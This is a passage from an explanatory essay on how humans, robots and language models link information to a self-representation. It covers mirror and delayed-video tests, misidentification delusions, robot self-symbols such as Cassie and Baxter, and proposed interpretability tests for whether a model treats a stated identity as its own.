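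### Watching yourself a few minutes ago

With children, researchers use a delay so that the movements on the screen no longer match the child's own. In the longitudinal study, the children returned at age four and played a game of finding a cracker under one of three containers. An experimenter touched each child's forehead while praising them, and on the third round left a large, brightly colored sticker there. Two minutes after the game, the child watched a video of it, starting from the third round.

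After 15 seconds, the experimenter pointed to the child on the screen and asked "Who is this?" She then pointed to the sticker, asked what it was and where it was now, and finally asked whether the child could find it. Children scored four points if they reached for the sticker before she asked anything, three if they reached after the first question, two after the second, one after the third, and none if they never did. The 55 children with usable results scored 1.8 on average, so even at four, many reached up only after she drew their attention to the sticker. Children usually master the task between three and five, depending on how long the delay is.

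Younger children often know, in a way, who is on the screen. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who helped develop the task in the 1990s, describes a three-year-old named Jennifer who said that the child in the video was Jennifer and had a sticker, and then asked why that child was wearing her shirt. She had apparently connected the figure with her own name but not with herself. She presumably knew that she was called Jennifer, so she could have inferred that the sticker was on her own head. Like some of Anderson's participants, she may have known an identity but failed to use it.

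Delayed video differs from a mirror in more than whether the figure moves with the child, so the results don't establish that two-year-olds can link themselves only to a figure that moves with them, or that they need two more years to do without this. Children also do much worse on the mark test with live video than with a mirror, although the movements still match. They have trouble using a video to learn about the present even when the video isn't about them, for example when it shows a surprising object in the room. A child may also recognize themselves in the delayed video without assuming that the sticker is still there, just as you can recognize yourself in an old photograph without checking your hair for the flowers you were wearing.

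It is also uncertain whether the two tasks measure the same ability. In the longitudinal study, the correlation between passing the mark test at two and the score on the delayed video at four was only 0.26, and not quite statistically significant. The children's interest in being copied at twelve months predicted the video score somewhat better, at 0.36.

Together with the photographs of fish, these results suggest that live matching is one source of evidence for a link, not part of the link. It may be the only good evidence for someone who has never seen their own face. Once they know their face, they can recognize it in a still picture.

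### When the reflection becomes a stranger

Some people lose the ability to recognize themselves in a mirror. According to *Using hypnosis to disrupt face processing*, about 2–7% of people with Alzheimer's disease take their own reflection for someone else, which is called mirrored-self misidentification. It can also occur with schizophrenia or after a stroke. Some patients treat the stranger as a companion, some are indifferent, and others are deeply suspicious. Many can still explain what a mirror is.

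The neuropsychologist Nora Breen interviewed one such patient, known as FE, in front of a mirror. When she pointed to her own reflection, he said it was her and, after a moment, remembered her name. When she pointed to his, he said he didn't know what to call the man. He said it made him feel a bit sick that this man "moves about freely with us", and that he tried not to be too friendly. FE could therefore link a reflection to the person standing beside him and, like Gallup's monkeys, failed only when the reflection was his own.

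Philosophers have used mental files to describe similar delusions about other people. Wilkinson (2015), in *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, describes recognition much as Recanati does, but stresses that you have to retrieve the lasting file you have on a person before you can join it to the buffer. Retrieval can go wrong in two ways, and Wilkinson matches each to a delusion:

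- In the Capgras delusion, a patient believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them. They fail to retrieve the lasting file and open a new one. One patient did this so often that she counted some 80 replacements of her husband.
- In the Frégoli delusion, a patient believes that a stranger is someone they know in disguise. They retrieve a lasting file that belongs to somebody else.

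The usual explanation of Capgras is that the patient sees a familiar face, doesn't feel the usual warmth, and infers that it must be another person. Wilkinson thinks the patient may not be inferring anything from the person's looks or the missing warmth. Judging that someone has red hair adds a fact to a file, whereas judging who they are connects two files, and facts about looks may not correct a fault in that connection. This would explain why it is useless to tell a Capgras patient that the man looks exactly like his father, which the patient already accepts.

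Wilkinson doesn't discuss mirrors, but the account extends to them with one change. FE can't have failed to retrieve his SELF file, because a person never puts that file away. He was presumably using it throughout the interview, such as when he felt sick or decided how friendly to be. He lacked a link from the man in the mirror to this file. Without one, he seems to have built up a lasting file on the man that included the man's habits and FE's opinion of him.

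Mouta, Fonseca Vaz and colleagues (2022), in *Who Is That Man I See Staring Straight Back at Me?*, report a case that looks more like retrieving the wrong file. A disoriented 72-year-old man, whose brain scans showed widespread shrinkage, took his reflection for his son. Sons often look like their fathers, so after failing to link the figure to himself, the man may have linked it to the nearest match, his file on his son.

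The two kinds of delusion can also occur together. *The Comorbidity of Reduplicative Paramnesia, Intermetamorphosis, Reverse-Intermetamorphosis, Misidentification of Reflection* describes an adolescent who had both Capgras syndrome and the delusion about reflections. This fits the idea of a general problem with connecting files, but the patient had too many other problems for the case to establish one.

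None of this explains why the link fails. Some patients have trouble recognizing faces, and others can no longer use what they know about mirrors. But either kind of patient could still wave and see the stranger wave back, so many researchers think a second problem, with weighing evidence, must keep the delusion going. Wilkinson accepts that talk of files is partly a redescription. It is useful here because it separates two things a patient might have lost, a connection that guides action and one he can use in reasoning. If someone like FE wiped a smudge off his own face while insisting that the man in the mirror was a stranger, he would have lost only the second.

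### A robot at the mirror

Matching movements is simple enough to program. In 2009, the computer scientists Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati described a robot that could pick out its own reflection without knowing what it looked like. It first spent four minutes moving its arm and watching the result, and so learned how closely the movements it saw followed the commands to its motors. For each thing in view, it then compared three hypotheses:

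- The thing is the robot itself, so it moves when the motors run.
- It is another animate being, so it moves at times of its own.
- It is inanimate, so it seldom moves unless something else moves it.

The robot tracked the probability of each hypothesis, given everything the thing had done so far. In 20 experiments, it reliably classified its mirror image as itself and the person nearby as another animate being. Gold and Scassellati also had someone copy the robot's movements. If the robot had first seen this person move independently for as little as five seconds, it still treated them as someone else throughout a minute of copying. If the person had copied it from the start, the robot would presumably have mistaken them for itself.

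This robot carries out the first two steps at the mirror, because it keeps a record of the figure and gathers evidence about whose movements it is seeing. It then labels part of an image "self", but it has no file of facts about itself to which it could add the figure's other properties. If someone had put a hat on the robot, the hat would have appeared in the region labeled "self", and the robot would have done nothing about it. Boyle's worry about animals also applies here, because the label records only that the robot controls what it sees.

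In 2021, Matej Hoffmann and colleagues studied the later steps with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They trained a neural network to reproduce the robot's unmarked face. When someone put a mark on the face, the network reproduced that spot badly. The robot then reached for the corresponding place on its own head, using a previously learned mapping from positions in the image to arm positions.

Nao moves its hand to its own face, so it passes the mirror test by the usual standard. But it gets only the position of a mark from the reflection, and it can use that information only to move its arm. Someone who links a reflection to themselves can also learn from it that they look tired, decide to go home early, and then drop both the belief and the plan on finding that the mirror was a window.

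## Linking in systems programmed to represent themselves

A programmer who wants a system to learn something about itself, and to take it back if it was wrong, has to decide exactly what changes in memory when the system accepts an identity. Perry's library card makes a convenient example. Suppose a program models what Perry knows about three people and stores it in these records:

| Record | Contents |
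|---|---|
| SELF | Is leaving the country tomorrow; teaches at the university |
| HOLDER (of card 1234567) | Owes $40 in fines; teaches at the university |
| LIBRARIAN | Is annoyed with HOLDER |

Perry then finds the card in his coat pocket and thinks "I am the holder of card 1234567".

### The two operations

The program links the records by adding an edge between SELF and HOLDER. This edge is a separate entry that the program can later delete, and adding it does not change the contents of either record. When the program looks up a record, it also collects the contents of every other record it can reach along such edges, so looking up SELF now returns the $40 fine as well as the trip.

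To merge the records, the program creates a new one with the contents of both and deletes the old ones. It also has to change every reference to the old records, so that the entry for the librarian's annoyance, for example, points to the new one. And it has to redirect the first-person channels, which would otherwise send information about Perry's hunger to a deleted record.

Either way, the program can conclude that Perry should pay $40 today. Suppose a colleague then asks for his card back, because he had borrowed Perry's coat and left the card in the pocket. If the program linked the records, it deletes the edge and then every conclusion that depended on it. It can find those conclusions if it noted what each one depended on. Perry no longer needs to pay, but he is still leaving tomorrow, and the holder of the card still owes $40.

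If the program merged the records, the combined list doesn't show which man owes the money, and "teaches at the university" appears once, although it belongs to both men. To reverse the merger, the program must have stored:

- which old record each fact came from, including those that were in both
- which references it redirected, and where they used to point
- how each later fact arrived, such as through Perry's stomach or on a notice that gave the card number
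- any fact it threw out because the records disagreed
- what each conclusion depended on

With a link, the program needs only the last of these, because it never mixed the records. A program that stores the whole list has more or less kept both records and a note joining them, so a fully reversible merger is much like a link plus a combined copy that speeds up retrieval. Anderson's participants may have had something similar, since they answered from the combined facts more and more easily but could still sort most of them by label.

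### How errors spread along a chain

Retrieval can follow more than one link. Suppose Perry is 90% sure that he holds the card, and 90% sure that the holder is whoever left a red umbrella in the reading room. If the program links all three records, looking up SELF also returns "owns a red umbrella".

If the two identities are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If they aren't independent, it is still at least 80%. Each identity has a 10% chance of being false, so even if they are never false together, the chance that one is false is 20%.

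The risk grows with the length of the chain. With seven independent identities, each 90% probable, the chance that all are true is about 48%. If the program treats every edge as certain, a fact that reaches SELF along such a chain has more likely than not passed through at least one false identity. The program can avoid this by storing a probability with each edge, but not if it merges the records at every step, because merging removes the edges.

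A false edge also does more damage when it connects large groups of records. If the program has linked five records to one another and five others to one another, a false edge between the two groups makes it treat 25 new pairs of records as being about the same person. Deleting that edge separates all 25 pairs again.

### Keeping two nodes for one thing

Linking of this sort has a long history in artificial intelligence. A semantic network is a data structure whose nodes stand for things or statements and are connected by labeled arrows. Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, describe one in which each node stands for a way of thinking of something, not for the thing itself. The Morning Star and the Evening Star have separate nodes, although both are Venus. When the program learns this, it keeps both nodes and adds another for the statement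 that the two have the same referent.

Because the identity has its own node, the network can also represent what people think about that identity. If the program merged the nodes for the two stars, it couldn't distinguish John's not knowing that the Morning Star is the Evening Star from his not knowing that the Morning Star is the Morning Star.

Maida and Shapiro apply this to a puzzle by the computer scientist John McCarthy. Pat knows Mike's phone number, Ed dials Mike's phone number, and Mary has the same number as Mike. It follows that Ed dials Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. So a program that links two representations can't transfer every fact from one to the other.

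In this network, a fact passes from one linked representation to another only through an inference rule. The rule applies to relations such as dialing, where it doesn't matter how anyone thinks of the number, but not to knowing. People who know that the two numbers are the same are an exception. If Tony knows that Mike and Mary have the same number and then learns Mike's, the program can conclude that he knows Mary's too.

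Retrieval in the library example needs the same restriction. If the dean is wondering who holds card 1234567, the program shouldn't conclude that the dean is wondering who Perry is.

These rules still allow mistakes. The program treats anyone who knows a thing as also knowing everything the network records about it, apart from identities. So, given the facts about Pat and Ed, it answers yes when asked whether Pat knows that Ed dials Mike's number. Maida and Shapiro acknowledge this and say that preventing it would take more specialized rules or a way of marking which facts define a concept.

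They allow merging, which they think makes a program more efficient as long as nobody's knowledge or beliefs are at issue. But the program may have to split the merged node later. Suppose it is told that Mike and Mary live together, and so stores one node for their number. It is then told that Pete doesn't know that Mike's number is the same as Mary's. To represent this, it has to create a node for each description and state that both have the same referent as the old node. This is easier than undoing a false merger, because Mike's number is still the same as Mary's and the facts stored at the old node can stay there.

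Maida and Shapiro also predicted that Anderson's participants would not have copied facts from one node to the other if every sentence they memorized had begun with "John believes that", because they would have needed to keep John's ways of thinking separate. Maida and Shapiro didn't test this, and they suspected it would be hard to make participants take the word "believes" seriously.

The two nodes in all these examples have different descriptions, but they don't have to. Philosophers have also modeled thought with graphs that don't specify how a brain or a computer stores them. Each dot stands for one way the thinker has someone in mind, and the arrows show how the thinker takes people to be related.

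A woman might meet the same waiter twice and think he is two people. She later forgets both meetings, so she believes exactly the same things about "each" waiter. Her graph still has two dots that stand for him. If she thinks that one waiter will vote for the other as employee of the month, the arrow runs from one dot to the other. The waiter would be voting for himself, but she has no reason to conclude that anyone will vote for himself. If she had only one dot, the arrow would loop back to it and she could draw that conclusion at once.

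So two records can be separate even if their contents are identical. This matters for a program that decides which records to link by comparing them, since the woman's two records would look the same if she had met identical twins.

### A robot with a node for itself

None of these nodes stands for the system that contains the network. Stuart Shapiro included such a node in a program called Cassie, which he and his colleagues ran both in simulation and on a wheeled robot with cameras. *Embodied Cassie* (Shapiro 1998) describes a room where the robot responded to simple English from two people, Stu and Bill. The room also contained a green robot and three identical red ones. In tests with the physical robot, a yellow cube stood in for Stu, a blue cube for Bill, and colored balls for the other robots.

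Everything that Cassie's network records about Cassie uses one node, B1. The label has no special meaning. What makes B1 the self-node is that it is the value of a variable called \*I, which several parts of the program use:

- **Understanding and producing sentences.** When Stu says "you", the program takes him to mean the node in \*I. When he says "I", it uses another variable, \*YOU, which holds the node for whomever Cassie is talking to. The program does the reverse when it produces a sentence, so the node for Bill comes out as "Bill" in a sentence to Stu and as "you" in a sentence to Bill.
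- **Planning.** The network contains general rules, such as that an agent must be looking at something before going to it. When Cassie has to act, the planner applies these rules to whichever node is in \*I.
- **Recording actions.** The function that starts an action also adds a statement to the network that B1 is performing it.

The last of these is a first-person channel. Cassie doesn't have to observe a robot going toward Bill and then identify itself as that robot. In another example, from Shapiro's (2004) *Interests and Background Relevant to Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Stu tells Cassie that John went to the green robot and later sends Cassie to it too. When Bill asks who went to the green robot, Cassie names John and adds "I went to the green robot". The network stores both facts in the same form, although the first came from Stu's statement and the second from Cassie's own action.

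An entry made this way will be about the right robot, but it can still be false. On the physical robot, the functions finished long before the wheels stopped, so Cassie could report "I went to Bill" while still crossing the floor. When someone told Cassie to go to the green robot and then to Bill, it finished processing the first command so quickly that it seemed to skip that command. Shapiro concluded that the program needed feedback from the motors and sensors.

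Cassie can also give its name, because the network stores "Cassie" as a fact about B1, its self-node. A sentence about Cassie would presumably lead to that node, as the duty roster led Elwood to his SELF file before his injury. But Cassie never had to find out that the name was its own. If it read that the robot with a certain serial number needed repairs, it would have to open a new node, and Shapiro describes no procedure for checking whether that node and B1 stood for the same robot.

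### When "me" is a fact in the network

An earlier version of Cassie shows why it is better to mark the self-node with a variable than with a statement such as "B1 is me". *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports* (Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe, 1997) discusses sentences like "John believes that he himself is rich", which report a belief that John would express with the word "I". Castañeda had pointed out in the 1960s that such sentences cause trouble for the seemingly safe rule that if someone knows something, it is true.

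The earlier version stored a sentence of this sort in two parts. To represent John's knowing that he himself was rich, it recorded that John knew two things about someone, X:

1. X is me.
2. X is rich.

In a demonstration, the researchers gave Cassie the rule about knowledge and told the system that it was poor. They then told it that John knew that he was rich. Cassie applied the rule to both parts of John's knowledge and concluded that X was "me" and that X was rich. It reported, "I infer I am rich".

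In John's thoughts, "X is me" is about John, but when the program copied it out, it became about Cassie. Rapaport and colleagues solved the problem by removing such statements from the network. The new version uses a single node for John as both the knower and the person he knows about. The rule now correctly derives "John is rich" from "John knows that John is rich". The program stores John's name as a separate fact about his node, so the representation doesn't imply that John thinks of himself by name.

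Cassie marks its own node with a pointer that isn't part of the network, so no rule about what people know can copy it. This is a programmer's version of Perry's view that a record is the SELF file because of what it does, not what is written in it.

The network can also represent someone who doesn't realize that he is thinking about himself. Suppose Oscar sees himself in a mirror, doesn't recognize himself, and thinks that the man he sees is rich. Cassie can't use one node for both, since that would mean that Oscar believes he himself is rich. It uses separate nodes for Oscar and the man he has in mind, and records as its own belief that they are the same person. When Oscar realizes who the man is, Cassie adds that Oscar believes this too. Rapaport and colleagues call this step a merger, but both nodes remain, so by the definitions above it is a link within Cassie's model of what Oscar thinks.

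### How news about a robot becomes news about itself

Cassie's pointer determines which node is the self-node, but not how information about "some robot" reaches that node. Anderson and Perlis work through this problem with an imaginary robot, JP-B4, which is leaking oil. It sees oil on the floor and stores the fact that some robot is leaking. The designers want JP-B4 to end up at the repair shop.

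Giving the robot the word "I" doesn't help it act on information about itself. Suppose its procedure for leaks is to find the leaking robot, grab it and tow it to the shop. If it stores "I am leaking oil", it will look for a robot called "I" and report that it can't find one. But suppose the procedure makes an exception for the robot's own name, "JP-B4", and has the robot drive itself to the shop. Then "JP-B4 is leaking oil" has the right effect, even if the robot never uses "I".

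Anderson and Perlis conclude that a symbol represents the self for a robot if it meets three conditions:

- The robot uses the symbol to represent something.
- The symbol represents that robot.
- Any action the robot means to direct at what the symbol stands for will in fact affect that robot.

Perry's description "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry, but not the third. If he decides to stop the only bearded philosopher in the market without realizing that he is that philosopher, he will keep pushing his cart.

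The next problem is how the system files facts under the right symbol. This is easy for some sensors. A sensor in JP-B4's elbow can only measure the angle of that elbow, so the designers can have it store every reading under "JP-B4". A camera is harder because it shows many objects. Anderson and Perlis suggest measuring all positions from the robot, so that the robot is always at the zero point of its own map, and filing whatever the camera shows about the object at that point under "JP-B4".

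This isn't enough if the camera moves or can't capture the whole body, so they add a map of the body that the joint sensors keep up to date. If the camera shows oil at the place where the map puts JP-B4's elbow, the program files the leak under "JP-B4" without checking whose elbow it is.

They stress that this is a way of sorting information and not a judgment. It can still go wrong, for example if another robot's leaking arm is resting on JP-B4's elbow. But it gives the robot some facts about itself that don't depend on an identity judgment, and it can use these to make one. Suppose a message arrives by radio that the robot in bay 3 is leaking oil:

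1. The program opens a record for the robot in bay 3 and adds the leak.
2. JP-B4's position sensor has already stored, under "JP-B4", that it is in bay 3.
3. The program knows that a bay holds only one robot, so it links the two records.
4. The leak passes along the link, and JP-B4 drives to the shop.

If the position sensor turns out to be faulty, the program can delete the link and cancel the trip, but it should keep the information that the robot in bay 3 is leaking.

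Anderson and Perlis also describe what would happen if robots pooled their information without recording whose it was. On a search-and-rescue team, for example, every robot might have access to what all the others see and believe. JP-B4 sees a train coming and needs to run, while KQ-C5 needs to keep still to avoid a tiger. If the robots mix up which of them is in which situation, the train may crush JP-B4 and the tiger may maul KQ-C5. Each robot can use what the others know, but only its own perceptions should go into the record that directly guides its movements.

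### Robots that hear themselves speak

A robot that can talk can also perceive itself from the outside, by picking up its own voice through its microphone. Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016), in *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, discovered this by accident. They had trained a Baxter robot to respond to any command containing the word "Julia" by pointing at another robot named Julia and saying "I see Julia and I'm pointing to her". Because that sentence also contains "Julia", the robot treated its own speech as a new command and repeated the response until someone stopped it. It used the word "I" correctly each time, but nothing in the program connected the voice it heard with its own speech.

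The researchers fixed this with a method based on how the brain seems to track the body's movements. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy and uses it to predict what the movement will feel like, which may be why you can't tickle yourself. Similarly, when Baxter starts to speak, the program stores a note of what it is saying and compares the expected sound with what the microphone picks up. The robot obeys a spoken command only if it is not saying those words itself. If it is speaking but the microphone picks up nothing, it asks whether its microphone is muted.

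Unlike pairing a shape with oneself, this lets the robot conclude who is speaking. But the program mainly uses that conclusion to ignore the sound. The evidence of a link would be better if the robot could also learn about itself from the voice, for example by noticing that the voice was too quiet for Stu to hear and moving closer to him.

In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues used a robot's voice in this way, as evidence about the robot. They based their test on a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which three robots each get one of five pills. Three of the pills do nothing, and the other two make a robot unable to speak. A person asks the robots which pill they took, but they don't know.

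The researchers tapped each of three small Nao robots on the head instead of giving it a pill, and muted two of them. When someone asked "Which pill did you receive?", each robot tried to prove that it hadn't taken a pill that would silence it. None could, so each tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. That robot heard itself, added this to what it knew, and tried the proof again. This time it succeeded and said "Sorry, I know now!"

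The robot reasons that a robot that took a silencing pill couldn't speak, that it has just spoken itself, and that it therefore didn't take one. If it relies on what it hears, the premise that it has just spoken is identification-dependent, because it has to take the voice to be its own. The robot works out only which pill it took, though some reports describe it as working out which of the three robots it is.

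In a simulation of the same test, the researchers supplied the second step themselves. After the simulated robot's first proof failed, the system added a first-person formula meaning that the robot knew it had said "I don't know". A person then typed the question again. The researchers explain that the formula replaces a complex process of perception that they didn't model. The question was about a robot called R3, but the formula was about "I", so the proof needs the identity "I am R3". The researchers don't list this among their premises, so the program presumably treated the two symbols as standing for the same robot from the start.

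With the physical robots, the program did use sound from a microphone, but Bringsjord and colleagues don't explain how each robot recognized its own voice. This is a serious gap because each of the two muted robots had just tried to say "I don't know" and may well have heard the third robot say the same thing in a similar voice. If a muted robot mistook that voice for its own, it would conclude that it hadn't been silenced.

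Brody and colleagues criticize the experiment for apparently relying on outward signs of speech and not on the robot's knowledge that it had started to speak. They point out that a robot's voice can change, and that other robots may use the same speech software. But their own method might also fail to stop a muted robot from mistaking another robot's voice for its own. A muted robot has also started to say "I don't know", and it hears the words it expects, so it could detect the mistake only from small differences in timing or direction.

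Bringsjord doesn't believe any of these robots are conscious, and the researchers describe the work as engineering a system to pass a test. That makes it even more important to know which parts of the test the system passes on its own.

### What the programmers supplied

| System | What enters the self-record directly | How the system gets its identity judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Cassie | Its own actions | It makes none about itself; its name is in the self-node from the start |
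| JP-B4 (imaginary) | Readings from its joints and position sensor, and whatever the camera shows where its body is | It can match a description with what its sensors have stored |
| Baxter | What it is currently saying | It compares the expected sound with the sound it hears |
| Simulated robot with pills | A first-person formula about what it said | The programmers supply the result |
| Nao robots with pills | Not described | It takes a voice to be its own, by a method that the researchers don't describe |

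In each case, the designers chose the self-record and what would feed into it. That alone is not an objection, since people don't choose which stomach they feel either. The more important question is whether the system or a programmer makes the identity judgment. By this standard, Baxter makes more of that judgment itself than the simulated robot with the pill does, although Baxter's conclusion sounds much less impressive.

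The programmers also chose which two things to compare. Baxter compares the voice it hears with its own speech because Brody and colleagues wrote a rule that makes it do so. In a simulated mirror test, Bringsjord's group likewise gave a robot the rule that anything that matches its movements twice is its reflection. Perry had no such rule in the supermarket and had to think of comparing himself with the shopper whose sack was torn.

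A more general rule might not be hard to write. A program with 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs it could link, but only 999 of them include SELF. It could therefore check every new description against its self-record, including those of a leaking robot or a late borrower. Deciding how good a match has to be would be harder, and the program would also need to drop the link when a better match turned up. The researchers who built these robots don't report testing either ability. They could have done so by playing Baxter a recording of its own voice, or by telling the talkative Nao that the voice it had heard belonged to the robot next to it.

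## What would separate a link from an association in a trained network

Cassie's programmers could point to the variable that marked its self-node. Nobody can do this with a language model, a neural network that learns to continue text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well, and none of these weights has a label such as SELF. Researchers therefore have to recognize any link between two bodies of information by its effects.

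Clarke's account of files allows for this. A file needs no particular physical form, since a folder in a cabinet and a directory on a computer can do the same job. It only has to make the system treat several properties as belonging to one individual. Links should likewise be defined by what they do.

A neural network could contain links as well as associations, even though training only strengthens and weakens connections. Learning in a brain also changes connections between cells, and people still accept identities. A network's learned connections would amount to a link if together they did what a link does.

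### A model told that it is Model K

Suppose a language model has learned four invented facts about a system called Model K:

- A company in Tartu trained Model K.
- Model K gets long multiplications wrong unless it uses a calculator.
- Model K's files belong in a folder called "heron".
- Model K goes offline at 6 p.m.

Researchers tell the model "You are Model K". They then ask it who trained it, and they give it a report to write and save. It has a calculator and can choose among several folders. For comparison, they run the same model with three other messages:

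- **Resemblance:** "You resemble Model K."
- **Co-mention:** twenty sentences such as "You and Model K both run in this building".
- **Correction:** "You are Model K", followed later by "That was a mistake. Model K is another system."

This experiment is hypothetical. The six tests below are a derivation from the functions of linking, not a published set:

1. *Arbitrary facts transfer.* After one identity statement, a linked model should apply all four facts to itself, and also any that arrive later, such as that Model K has moved to Helsinki. An association would only make facts about Model K come to mind more easily, so the model might apply some to itself and not others.
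2. *Facts transfer in both directions.* Suppose the model tries to open a spreadsheet and fails. If someone then asks what Model K can open, a linked model should leave out spreadsheets. An association can run in one direction only.
3. *Facts don't transfer without an identity.* If you resemble Model K, you may share its trouble with multiplication, but you have no reason to use its folder. Co-mention gives no reason to share anything, yet it is just what strengthens an association.
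4. *Transfer stops when someone denies the identity.* After the correction, a linked model should stop applying the four facts to itself but still be able to state them about Model K. An association has no premise to give up, so the correction might leave it as strong as before.
5. *The identity affects action.* A linked model should save its report in "heron" without a reminder. An association might put the word "heron" into its answers without affecting where it saves anything.
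6. *One internal state affects all of these.* If researchers alter the state that carries the link, the model's answers and actions should change together. If separate associations produce them, researchers should be able to change one and leave the others alone.

The table shows an illustrative pattern with invented numbers. Each number is how many of the four facts the model applies to itself on average.

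| | If the model forms a link | If it forms an association |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 0 |
| "You are Model K" | 4 | 2 |
| Resemblance | 1 | 2 |
| Co-mention | 0 | 3 |
| Correction | 0 | 2 |
| Applies facts about itself to Model K | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Saves the report in "heron" | Usually | No more often than other talk of "heron" would cause |
| Effect of altering one internal state | Answers and actions change together | Some change and others don't |

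The closest experiment so far is by Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. When they accessed OpenAI's GPT-4o through its programming interface, it didn't reliably identify itself. In a task that paired words with the names of AI models, it favored its own name only about half the time, as expected by chance. This rose to over 90% when it was told in a single line of instructions that it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1% when it was told that it was a rival. Models told they were "Kingo", a system the researchers had made up, preferred Kingo and its fictional maker.

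Lehr and colleagues also tried "You are not ChatGPT". This didn't produce the preference for ChatGPT, so merely mentioning the name can't explain the result. But the preference is a favorable attitude, and an attitude could spread along an association, since people also favor a shape that they have only paired with themselves. An arbitrary fact, such as the name of a folder, would be a better test.

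### Which failures would count against a link

A model shouldn't need a perfect score, since Anderson's participants sometimes failed to use identities they knew. A model that applied two of the four facts to itself after "You are Model K" and none after the control messages would be better evidence of a link than one that applied all four in every condition.

Failure in one direction is also weaker evidence than it might seem. A language model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't name Mary Stone's husband. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) suggest that this known weakness arises because the network represents a person one way when it processes text about them and another way when it predicts their name as an answer, and fails to connect the two.

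To test this, they trained ordinary networks on facts in which each person and relation had its own single symbol instead of a name made up of several parts. The networks could then reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, scoring at least 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. A model might therefore store an identity but fail to retrieve it in one direction. Researchers should state the identity in both orders, "You are Model K" and "Model K is you", before they treat a one-way failure as evidence against a link.

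The correction is harder to interpret, because facts that persist after it haven't necessarily spread by association. A model that had merged its records would apply all the facts in both directions, and might continue to after the correction because it would have no separate identity claim to drop. People, too, may keep conclusions they drew from an identity they no longer accept. The control messages help distinguish a merger from an association, because a merger, like a link, should require an identity statement, not just twenty joint mentions.

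A link seems to require that the model apply at least some arbitrary facts to itself more often after the identity statement than after the controls, and that it do so because it treats itself and the person they describe as the same. The model needs to act on the link only if the claim is about a SELF file, because it could link two names for someone else without acting on it. Finding a single internal state that stores the link would be strong evidence, but a network might store a link in several places.

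No single test is enough. The model could pass the first test with a learned habit of completing sentences about "you" with facts about whatever name followed "you are". But if that habit also covered new facts, worked in both directions, guided action and stopped after a correction, it would do everything that a link does. On a functional account like Clarke's, there would then be no reason to call it a mere association.

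### Reading an identity and changing it

As a network processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often study these with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A probe could probably learn to tell whether the model had read "You are Model K" or "You resemble Model K". This would show very little, because the two messages contain different words and so their activations have to differ somewhere. The network might not use that difference to determine where to save a file. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a property can be readable from activations without affecting the output.

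Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and applied a truth probe to its activations. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to the probe but not much to the model's output changed 6% of the answers. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27%, and removing random features changed 1%.

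To find out what a network uses, researchers therefore have to intervene. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes two ways of doing so. In amnesic probing, they remove the information that a probe has found and see whether the model's behavior changes. In activation patching, they copy part of the activations from one run into another and see whether this is enough to produce the behavior. Applied to Model K, patching would work like this:

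1. Run the model with "You are Model K" and store its activations.
2. Run it again with "You resemble Model K", but replace the part of its activations that differs between the two messages with the stored values.
3. See who it says trained it, where it saves the report, and whether it applies facts about itself to Model K.
4. Do the reverse, by copying from the resemblance run into the identity run.

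If the copied part carries a link, the model should behave in step 3 as if it had read the identity statement, and should stop doing so in step 4. Its knowledge of Model K and its ability to do unrelated tasks should stay the same. Copying random parts of the same size should have little effect.

It also matters where in the text researchers make the change. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that the complete state just before a word must contain whatever the network needs to produce that word. Swapping that state will probably change the word, no matter what the state represents. It would be better to intervene at the identity statement, before the model has processed any questions.

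An experiment on a different property shows what success could look like. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text into conversations either as the model's own earlier message or as someone else's. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the model's own message. Six of those 13 still couldn't identify their own messages, so the information was present but they didn't use it for this task.

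The researchers then replaced this mark with the one for a user's message in six models, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. Before the change, the models claimed their own messages as theirs. Afterward, they did so at most 7% of the time. The change also affected a guessing game that didn't ask who had written anything. The writer of a message says they will choose a secret number. The model should say "Go ahead" if it wrote the message and guess if the user wrote it. In every version of the game that worked well enough to test, editing the mark shifted the model's role in the predicted direction. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the message's content and about multiplication.

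This mark only separates the model's messages from other people's, so it isn't a link to a name. But a single kind of edit changed both what the models said about themselves and what they did when nobody asked, which is what the sixth test checks for.

Even then, researchers would have to work out what the state represents. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) makes this point about experiments on emotion. Researchers at Anthropic found activation patterns in Claude that correspond to emotions such as desperation, and changing these patterns changed the model's behavior. But the model used the same patterns for its own character, for users and for people in stories. Similarly, a state that makes facts about Model K apply to "I" might represent only that whoever is speaking in this text is Model K. Researchers could check by making the same edit while the model writes dialogue for a character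 in a story.

### Links in the prompt and links in the weights

So far, the identity has come from the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This sort of link can last only as long as that text is available, so in a new conversation without the statement, the same network has no information that it is Model K. Researchers can also train a network on the identity, so that it is stored in the weights and available in every conversation.

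The facts about Model K can likewise be in the prompt or in the weights. If both the facts and the identity are in the prompt, the model can combine them as it writes. If the facts are in the weights and the identity is in the prompt, it has to retrieve what it learned under the name "Model K". If both are in the weights, it has to combine them when neither is in the prompt. This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that the prompt doesn't state. A model could pass the tests in the first case and fail them in the last. It would then be able to use an identity given in the prompt, but would not have stored one in a form it could use.

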